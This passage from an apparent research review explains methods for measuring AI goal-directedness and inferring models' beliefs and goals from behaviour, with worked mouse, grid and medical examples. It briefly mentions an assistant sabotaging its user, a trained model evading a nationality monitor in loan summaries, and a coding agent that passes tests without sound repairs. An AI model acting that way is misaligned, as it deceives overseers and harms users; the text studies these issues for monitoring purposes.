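A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. These scores measure evidence against pure chance. To reach odds of 100 to 1, an observer would need an average of about 24 runs of the 80% mouse, but only seven of the perfect one.

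MacDermott and colleagues prove three results about the measure. First, the score stays the same if every utility u becomes a × u + b, for any nonzero a. It should, because the units of utility are arbitrary. A simpler method, which fixes β at 1, fails this requirement. Doubling all the utilities then changes the accuracy for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, although the mouse has not changed. Second, the score ranges from zero, for a system that acts at random, to the sum of log n over all the decisions, for a system that always takes the uniquely best action. Larger problems therefore allow higher scores. Third, the score is zero if the system's decisions cannot affect the utility.

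Because a can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues say the score measures how unlikely it is that the system's performance is an accident, and perfect avoidance is as unlikely to be accidental as perfect pursuit. They note that one could make the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance, but they leave it unsigned for simplicity. Anyone using the measure to monitor an AI system would need the sign, since an assistant that reliably sabotaged its user's projects would otherwise score as high for helpfulness as one that reliably advanced them.

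When the observer does not know the goal, a search can look for the utility function that best predicts the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a 4-by-10 grid where an agent must cross from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge. They calculated the best policy for a goal of one square, then widened the goal one square at a time to a strip of four. The score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, with a low of 16.8 at three squares, because a larger target is easier to hit by luck. The best utility function the search found scored between 32 and 35 throughout. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrow goal containing only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the wider goal for which the policy was optimal. An observer who adopted the narrow goal might then be wrong about what a similar agent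 would do if something blocked the nearest squares.

The choice of outcomes also affects the score. If the observer counts a system's own actions as outcomes, any deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because a utility function can reward exactly what the policy does. Newell warned about preferences that copy the policy in this way. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal little. If the observer leaves out the outcome the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

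MEG's most serious limitation for prediction is that it describes behaviour only in the situations where the system acted. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ at the first step and so lead to different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observers might distinguish true goals from spurious ones by deliberately changing the situation, an approach two of them had proposed with others two years earlier.

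### Changing what the actions do

A system can produce the best possible result by accident. For example, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it has no goal of stopping the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Discovering Agents* to criticise the method of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does. They add that the method cannot work when a system has very few possible behaviours. If a system only goes left or right once, the description of its behaviour is already so short that no goal could shorten it.

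They propose instead that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can head left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and one that heads left gets it with probability 0.3. The experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and gives it enough trials to learn this. Heading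 left is now the best policy. If the mouse switches, its earlier choice depended on the consequences of that choice.

The experimenter can also test what the mouse values for its own sake by making the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that cares only about cheese will then stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training would have produced a different policy in a different world, but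 the finished policy is frozen and generally would not adapt. In such cases the evidence for a goal comes from how the system was made, as in Dennett's design stance.

Language-model agents are harder to classify. Their weights are frozen too, but an agent may choose another command after reading that the copy command now deletes files. Modellers could count this as a change of policy or as the old policy responding to a new observation. The experiment is worth doing either way, because it separates goals from habits that had the same results under the old conditions.

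The method can also correct mistakes about which parts of a system are agents. A common design for reinforcement learning has two components: a critic, which estimates how much reward each action would bring, and an actor, which takes the action the critic rates highest. The critic is trained only to make accurate estimates, so a researcher who treated it as the only agent would conclude that the system was not trying to influence its reward. Kenton and colleagues show that their procedure identifies both the actor and the critic as agents, and that a coarser description of the whole system has a single agent, which does try to influence its reward.

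The procedure provably always identifies the right agents and goals, but only under strong assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, so a system that pursued a goal but was too inept to adjust would fail the test. The experimenter must also be able to change how the world works and let the system learn of the change.

MacDermott and colleagues also object that Kenton and colleagues' procedure depends on how the modeller writes the causal model. The modeller must label some variables as *mechanisms*, such as the slipperiness of the ice, and separate them from ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position. The same model can be written with or without mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. Its result is also yes or no, whereas MEG gives a degree. However, MEG as it stands does not account for changed conditions, which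 MacDermott and colleagues describe as its main drawback. Calculating MEG before and after such changes might combine the advantages of both methods, but they leave this to future work.

### Ability and effort in language models

A system may fail at a task because it cannot do it or because it does not use the abilities it has. Scores based on success alone mix the two together. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them. They define goal-directedness more narrowly, as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

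(actual − random) / (full − random).

*Actual* is the model's average score on a task, *random* is the average score from random actions, and *full* is the average score it would get if it made full use of its abilities. For example, a model's goal-directedness would be 0.75 if it built towers 16.5 cm high on average, random actions built them 15 cm high, and full use of its abilities would make them 17 cm high. A model with poor abilities can have a goal-directedness of 1 if it makes full use of them. A result above 1 means the researchers have underestimated what the model can do.

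The tasks involve three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. There are four main tasks:

- In *Information Gathering*, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.
- In *Cognitive Effort*, it knows the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
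- In *Plan and Execute*, it must also build those towers, although each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one and each report from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- The *Combined Task* is the same except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

To estimate *full*, the researchers tested each ability separately. For example, they asked a model only to measure the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of an agent that made errors of that size for every block and built its tower from the two that seemed tallest. If the model built lower towers than the simulated agent, it had not used its full ability to measure.

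The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task and each test of a single ability 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall short on Information Gathering and the Combined Task, but by too little for the researchers to be certain.

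The clearest sign was that every model took fewer measurements per block when the heights were part of a larger task than when finding a height was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take several measurements, then went ahead without them and built suboptimal towers. The model was able to take more measurements and even said it should, so an observer could not have predicted its behaviour from its ability or its words.

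GPT-4 and GPT-4o also did less well when they had to plan the towers as well as build them. They built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but were no better than the other models when they had to do both. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes in Plan and Execute but still had very high goal-directedness, because they built as well in the full task as they did when they only had to build.

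Longer texts can make language models less accurate, which might have explained the results. To check, the researchers took the Gemini models through the separate steps in one continuous conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash in some settings. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse, but encouragement still left it far short of its full ability.

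The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was similar when the researchers counted how persistently models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, though the Gemini models did not fit the pattern. This suggests that a model's score on one task helps somewhat to predict its scores on others. But all the tasks involve stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the measure's predictive power would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. The models are also now old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

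How to interpret a low score also depends on the model's other goals, because the test measures only effort toward the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, and either would discourage repeated measurement. A model that takes one reading may be making little effort toward its only goal, or it may be balancing accuracy against brevity. Both descriptions fit the results equally well, but they predict different behaviour if someone tells the model that length does not matter.

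### Objections to these measures

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and the fit depends on how the modeller defines goals, agents and the environment. They recommend observing agents in realistic simulations instead, without assuming each one has a goal inside it. They do not object to using the measures as practical tools in suitable settings, as long as users state the assumptions. Their objections apply to different measures, and some are stronger than others.

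If a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that contains none, every path is equally good. Rajcic and Søgaard say that wandering at random is then indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that the definition behind MEG is too permissive. They raise the same worry about a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. However, MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is zero when a system cannot affect the utility, and the same calculation gives zero whenever all actions have the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that maze, so it does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, and MacDermott and colleagues also say that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there is none. The measure can therefore miss a goal that the mouse has, but it is not too permissive here. Watching the mouse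 again with cheese in the maze would help to show whether it has the goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' measure might handle such cases better, because it compares a system with the best it could do. But if every policy gets the same result, *actual*, *random* and *full* are all equal, and the formula is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

The same behaviour can fit several versions of a goal. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. This objection applies to every method that starts from a list of goals, including those of Orseau and colleagues and of MacDermott and colleagues. An observer can partly answer it by listing the different versions and testing the system where they call for different actions, because one will then score higher. Where they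 call for the same actions, no score based on behaviour can separate them. Other proofs set further limits on inferring which goal or belief an agent has.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, its goal-directedness toward tomorrow's state is at least as high as toward next week's. An observer can therefore detect a long-term goal early, but may mistake an intermediate step for the goal itself.

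**Several agents at once.** Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can smell the same cheese and watch each other as they decide where to go. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. This mutual dependence creates a loop in the causal diagram, and MEG is defined only for diagrams without loops. An observer can avoid the loop by treating one mouse as part of the environment, but only if that mouse's behaviour does not depend on what the other does.

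Kenton and colleagues do allow for several agents, such as the actor and the critic in their example, but they get their result by assuming that all the agents play an equilibrium, in which each responds optimally to the others. Rajcic and Søgaard see such assumptions as part of the problem, because they restrict which intentions the observer can consider, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Nobody has yet answered this objection well for large groups of interacting AI agents.

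In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) combine a behavioural definition of goal-directedness with a probe. They compare two ways of producing a policy. The first picks a reward function at random and finds a nearly optimal policy for it, and the second picks a policy at random. Their measure is how many times more likely the first method is to produce a given policy than the second. If both methods are used equally often, this ratio is P/(1 − P), where P is the probability that the policy came from the first method. A classifier can learn to estimate P from examples.

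Xu and Rivera first tried this on 10,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions. The best clue was how often a policy chose to stay where it was, which optimal policies did less often. They then trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, some using the error on every token and others using the error on only one random token in each text. The second method was meant to imitate a *sparse* reward, one that comes only rarely, which they associate with far-sighted behaviour. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activity learned to tell the two groups apart, and it still ranked them correctly when tested on copies trained on a different set of problems. It placed copies trained on ten tokens per text in between.

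Rajcic and Søgaard object that systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal states, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This experiment does not refute Xu and Rivera, because their classifier used the activity of a running model, not its weights. But all of Xu and Rivera's language models were copies of the same original, so it is still unknown whether such a probe would work on a different model. Xu and Rivera also showed only that their classifier could recognise a kind of training. They assumed, but did not test, that learning from one token in each text makes a model more goal-directed.

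Another objection is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by searching for anything yellow, with no internal state that stands for cheese. This is less of a problem for predicting what the mouse will do than for calling cheese its goal. An observer whose probe found "yellow" could correctly predict that the mouse would run to a yellow sponge, but an observer with only a record of its successes with cheese could not. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Rajcic and Søgaard's criticisms of purely behavioural measures and combines tests of behaviour with probes of internal activity.

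## Inferring beliefs from behaviour and predicting new situations

The grid-world tests of goal-directedness assume that the agent and the observer have the same map. If the triangle in Orseau and colleagues' test mistook a gap for a wall, it would take the long way round to its balloon, and the observer might conclude that it was clumsy or heading somewhere else. Outside artificial worlds, an observer seldom knows what an agent believes about its surroundings, and has to infer both those beliefs and the agent's goals from the same behaviour.

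### One action, many pairs of belief and desire

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. An observer can often work out one of these from the other two, but cannot work out beliefs and desires from the action alone.

Suppose an AI system decides whether to recommend a test for heart disease, and treats missing a case as c times as bad as ordering a needless test. If it believes a patient has the disease with probability p, it should recommend the test when p × c is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/(1 + c). The same recommendation could come from a system that puts the risk at 60% and treats the two errors as equally bad, or from one that puts the risk at 6% and treats a missed case as 19 times as bad, which gives a threshold of 5%.

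Observing more patients does not necessarily help separate a system's beliefs from its goals. The system recommends the test whenever the odds of disease, p/(1 − p), multiplied by c exceed 1. If it doubled its odds for every patient and halved c, the weight it gives to missed cases, all its recommendations would stay the same. The difference could still affect its recommendations given new information. If a doctor told both systems in the example that a patient's true risk was 20%, only the one with the 5% threshold would recommend the test.

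### Inverse reinforcement learning

Recovering a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The usual methods assume that the observer knows how the environment works and that the agent acts optimally, or optimally apart from random errors. Even then, more than one reward function fits the behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reviews two familiar kinds of ambiguity. The first comes from the arbitrary units of reward and is harmless, because changing the units does not change the order of preference. The second is that several rewards can favour the same behaviour in a particular environment, which an observer can resolve by watching the agent act optimally in enough different environments.

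Armstrong and Mindermann add another ambiguity, which observing a person in more environments may not resolve. People make systematic mistakes, so the observer also has to infer how they get from what they want to what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *planner*: a function p that takes a reward function R and gives a policy π. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. Even an observer who knows the whole policy still has to find a planner and a reward function with p(R) = π. Every possible reward function belongs to such a pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. Someone who loses every chess game, for example, may want to win but plan badly, or want to lose and plan well.

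Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that some absurd pairs are about as simple as possible:

- a planner that follows π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
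- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

A short program can calculate the policy from any pair that fits it, by applying the planner to the reward. Another short program can turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the absurd ones. A pair that people would recognise as somebody's real wants and weaknesses is probably more complex, since it has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons for believing this, but call it a conjecture.

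Their result about opposites does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives exactly the same behaviour and takes only a few extra instructions, so observers cannot use simplicity to distinguish an agent's goals from their opposites. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same limitation. All these results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct planner and reward were a single symbol, but they would have to know the correct pair first.

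Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* (assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational) that they cannot get from observation alone. Dennett makes this kind of assumption when he tells observers to ascribe to a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have.

An observer can still predict behaviour in an environment where the policy is already known, because every pair that fits gives the same predictions there. Problems arise when the observer uses the pair for anything else. For example, lessons would help a chess player who wants to win, but they would help a player who wants to lose to lose more convincingly. Without any assumption about how a person plans, an assistant that tried to give them what they wanted could not rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

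### Animals and language models

An animal's biology helps observers guess what it wants. Smith and colleagues note that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses in most situations, so an observer can concentrate on the animal's beliefs. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Because the dog clearly wants to go out, the owner can test these explanations by looking sceptical. If the dog keeps whining, that suggests a learned habit.

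Nobody has a comparable list for language models. One candidate is a desire to reduce training error, but Smith and colleagues compare this to claiming that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals don't think about.

A model's beliefs also depend much more on context than an animal's do. Researchers might test what a model believes by describing a slightly different situation and seeing whether its answer changes. But the new description may change what the model believes, prompt it to play a role or give it a reason to mislead, and all of these can produce the same answer. In a conversation, a model only produces text, so when it contradicts itself, observers have no separate action to show what it believes, as they would with a person who says one thing and does another.

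Smith and colleagues suggest that coding agents may give better evidence because they take actions, but their actions are not always easy to interpret either. They discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which then made the decision. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. It may have been planning to get round the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of writing that way about those applicants.

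Everyday attributions are often easier. Smith and colleagues give the example of a programmer who notices that Gemini, Google's model, "thinks" a project uses one software tool when it actually uses another, and corrects the prompt. The programmer set the task, so only the model's belief is in doubt.

### What behaviour can establish about a new situation

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer could predict an agent in the best case, when its goal is known and only its beliefs are uncertain. They make these assumptions:

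- The agent behaves as if it had a world model in the form of a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give the value of each variable from its causes, some of them hidden. To work out what would happen if somebody set a variable to a certain value, one replaces its equation with that value.
- It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model. The observer can see the utility, which runs from 0 to 1.
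- It is *grounded*, which means that its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the training environment.
- The observer has unlimited data on each decision and its results.

Even so, the observer does not know what the agent believes would happen under new conditions, because different sets of equations can give the same probabilities in training but different probabilities under those conditions.

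The *preference gap* between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, according to the agent's model of the new situation. The observer finds the smallest gap that any world model consistent with the data allows. If that gap is above zero, the agent will not choose the second decision. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if an observer can rule out at least one decision this way, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

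Theorem 1 covers new situations in which somebody fixes one or more variables at known values. It gives a test, using only observable quantities, of whether the observer can rule out a decision. The test is exact. If it fails, two world models fit all the data but favour different decisions, so better analysis of the same data would not help. Theorem 2 extends the test to agents observed in several environments. Theorem 3 shows that when an agent learns that the causes of some variable have changed, but not how, no amount of data from the old environment can rule out any decision.

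### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues imagine an AI system that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The outcome is 1 if the patient is healthy afterwards and 0 if not. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. Patients belong to five equally common types, which differ in ways nobody records. The system now has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows the outcomes in training and what two possible world models, A and B, predict for the new patients.

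| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Training, treatment 0 | Training, treatment 1 | A, treatment 0 | A, treatment 1 | B, treatment 0 | B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

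Both models reproduce the training data exactly. They also agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. Nobody has seen types 2, 3 and 5 with blood pressure at level 1, and the two models make different predictions about them. A system with model A would choose treatment 1, expecting 0.8 from it and 0.2 from treatment 0. With model B, it would choose treatment 0, expecting 0.8 from it and 0.4 from treatment 1.

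The system may not keep choosing treatment 1, although the training record would lead a casual observer to expect that it will. In that record, treatment 1 worked better overall. Among patients with blood pressure at level 1, it worked every time, while treatment 0 worked half the time.

The limits on the preference gap come from separating what the data settle from what they leave open:

1. In training, 40% of patients had blood pressure at level 1. Treatment 1 made all of them healthy, which contributes 0.4 to its expected utility in the new situation. Treatment 0 made half of them healthy, which contributes 0.2.
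2. The data do not show what would happen to the other 60% at level 1. They could add anything from 0 to 0.6 for either treatment.
3. The system may therefore expect between 0.4 and 1 from treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 from treatment 0.
4. The smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

The observer could rule out treatment 0 only if the first of these gaps were positive, and treatment 1 only if the second were. Both are negative, so the observer can rule out neither. The data still provide some information, because without them both limits would be −1.

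The same arithmetic shows how much more evidence the observer would need. Suppose a share s of the training patients had blood pressure at level 1, with the same success rates as before. The observer could rule out treatment 0 if s was greater than 0.5s + (1 − s), which means above two thirds. Even if treatment 1 always worked at that level and treatment 0 never did, s would have to be above one half. The observer therefore cannot use data of this kind to rule out either treatment when the new condition was rare in training, which is when a prediction is most needed.

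### What widens and narrows the limits

Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Smallest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The system's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues a hidden proxy for health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The proxy has no known relation to health | −1 | −1 |
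| Level 1 becomes more common, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |

The hidden proxy is a measure of health that the system has formed itself, which differs from the one doctors record. The limits in the third row assume that when the doctors' measure is good, the system's measure is also good at least 90% of the time. Without some such assumption, the observer can learn nothing about the new situation from behaviour. For the imagined coding agent that may want to fix programs or just to pass tests, an observer would also need to know how often passing tests coincided with sound repairs.

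The last row describes a move to older patients, 90% of whom have blood pressure at level 1. The observer and the system both know this figure but not what causes the difference. These limits are cautious, so the system may be more predictable than they suggest.

Approximate rationality also makes prediction harder. If the system reliably prefers the better treatment only when it expects an advantage of more than 0.1, the smallest gap must exceed 0.1 instead of zero. In the calculation above, the share of training patients at level 1 would have to exceed 73% instead of 67%.

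Observing the agent in several environments narrows the limits, because the observer can use the most informative environment for each decision. For example, if the new situation fixes both blood pressure and weight, results from a trial that fixed only blood pressure may help.

Knowing the causal structure can help even more. If no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, the success rates among patients already at level 1 would hold for everyone. Treatment 1 would then have an expected utility of 1 and treatment 0 of 0.5, so the system would be strongly predictable. Bellot and colleagues prove that the limits also tighten under the weaker assumption that no hidden factor affects both among patients who are alike in some recorded respect. But the system must know the causal structure too, because the prediction depends on its world model, not the observer's.

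Limits like these do not distinguish between likely and unlikely world models. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026), a later paper on causal inference, presents a model that takes a dataset and gives a probability distribution over the effects that the data leave open. The paper is not about predicting agents, but applied to them, its method would replace "either treatment is possible" with a probability for each treatment. The observer would first have to assume which world models an agent is likely to have.

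### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Some questions about an agent concern what it believes would have happened in different circumstances. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as fair in the agent's view if, according to its world model, people have the same expected utility as they would have had in a different group, such as another race or gender. Suppose the members of one group have an average outcome of 0.7 under a certain decision. An observer cannot tell from the data how they would have fared as members of the other group, so the agent may believe their average outcome would have been anything from 0 to 1. The difference could then be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always includes zero, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that an agent believes its decisions are unfair. The range also always has a width of 1, so an observer can never conclude that the agent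 believes they are close to fair.

Behaviour reveals more about harm. Bellot and colleagues define a decision as harming someone if that person would have been better off under a default decision. The observer has data on both decisions, but never for the same person. In the medical example, 60% of patients did well on treatment 1 and 40% on treatment 0, the default. If everyone who would do well on treatment 0 would also do well on treatment 1, choosing treatment 1 harmed nobody. If the two groups don't overlap, it harmed 40%. Both cases fit the data, so the agent's estimate of the share harmed must lie between 0 and 40%.

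In general, if a decision succeeds at rate r and the default at rate r₀, the harm lies between max(0, r₀ − r) and min(r₀, 1 − r). The theorem as printed gives max(0, r + r₀ − 1) and min(r, r₀), but these are the limits on the share of people who would do well under both decisions. The two formulas agree for treatment 1 in this example. Under the corrected formula, an agent whose decision succeeds 95% of the time cannot believe that the decision harms more than 5% of people.

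### Learning an agent's beliefs by giving it goals

An observer who can set an agent's goals can learn more than one who only watches. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of how its actions change the environment. It also proves that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices. This method infers a world model from a policy and known goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model.

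In this method, the observer asks the agent to choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that sometimes opens. The observer asks it to make the door open either exactly six times in nine pushes or exactly seven times, and the robot's first action shows which goal it is attempting. A capable robot attempts the more likely one. If it prefers six to both five and seven, it is acting as if each push had a chance of between 0.6 and 0.7 of opening the door. Setting goals over more pushes would narrow this range.

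Richens and colleagues show that the error in a recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent, goals with 51 steps guarantee an error of no more than 0.1. If an agent is competent only at getting immediate results, an observer cannot recover its world model this way at all.

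*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to agents that, like real ones, are good at some things and bad at others. It proves that if an imperfect agent's choices depend only on its current state and goal, its failure rate will exceed any fixed limit once the goals are complex enough. The paper therefore tests one effect at a time, such as whether a push opens the door, using goals that depend only on that effect. For an agent that handles those goals perfectly, the error is at most 1/(2(n + 1)) with n pushes, or 0.05 with nine. For effects that have not passed the test, a model that fits the agent's behaviour may not match the environment. The observer must also know the true probability already, so the test can confirm that an agent understands something but cannot reveal facts that only the agent knows.

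Both results assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original result to agents that see only part of that state. In the medical example, neither method would distinguish models A and B if the system could only choose treatments, because the models agree about what each treatment does in training. If the system could also set a patient's blood pressure, observers could distinguish the models from its choices between suitable goals.

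### How well language models fit the assumptions

Bellot and colleagues make assumptions that do not fit language-model agents, and they partly acknowledge this. Their causal models do not allow for feedback, which is common when an agent works in a loop with its tools. The observer needs data on every decision, including ones nobody would want an agent to try. And developers may train an agent never to do certain things, whatever the expected utility.

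In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether the answers of nine language models reflect steady beliefs at all. The models considered whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, the researchers asked 16 questions, some requesting a probability and others a decision. Many of the decisions were equivalent, such as acting if the probability is above 20%, acting when a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, and taking a bet that wins four points or loses one.

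Smolin and Wilder then represented the model's belief about each case by a single number. They required the chance of a "yes" decision to rise with this number, since otherwise the number could encode almost any pattern of answers. They estimated it from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They remained accurate for ways of posing the decision, and for whole subjects, that the researchers had left out when fitting the method. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate, and these models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet.

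The best models' stated probabilities had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined, so asking for a probability may be a practical way to fill in the belief side of the triad. But a belief may last only for one run. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning they had written first. The study covered only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. It supports the assumption that capable models act on something like beliefs, but does not test whether those beliefs are correct or how they would change under an intervention.

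Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used stated probabilities to infer models' preferences. They gave four models medical cases and asked for a probability of illness and, separately, for a decision to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. From these they estimated how heavily each model penalised a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral. Combined with the stated probabilities, these estimated penalties matched 61% to 82% of each model's decisions. Some decisions were easy to match because the models almost always deferred in certain settings. The models' own descriptions of their penalties matched only 24% to 60% of their decisions.

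The researchers also tested whether beliefs and preferences could vary independently, as the triad suggests. They told the models the correct probabilities and predicted how much their decisions would improve if only their beliefs changed. The predictions failed, with a weak negative correlation between predicted and actual improvement (−0.26). The models had begun to act as if deferring were worse than before. When Yamin and colleagues re-estimated the models' preferences from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75, but an observer could not have done this before seeing those decisions. Bellot and colleagues hold the agent's utility fixed while its situation changes, but in this experiment even telling a model a probability changed its apparent preferences.

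Agents may also fail to act on what they know. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in grid worlds described in text, and estimated their beliefs from their reports and internal activity. These reports and internal activity often gave more reliable information about the state of the world, and about which actions were valuable, than the agents' behaviour did. An observer who inferred beliefs from actions alone would therefore underestimate what such an agent knew.

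*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' beliefs lose coherence over extended interactions, so short tests can miss failures that appear late. An observer who correctly inferred an agent's beliefs at the start of a long task would have to check them again as the task went on.

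## When no single goal fits the behaviour

Attributing a goal to a system helps observers predict its behaviour well only if the system keeps acting on that goal. Because language models sample their words, the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs, and a goal that fits one run may not fit the next. Orseau and colleagues could explain an agent's change of course in a grid world by allowing for a switch of goals, but to predict the next run, an observer also needs to know how often such switches happen.

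### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They ran each model many times on the same task and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

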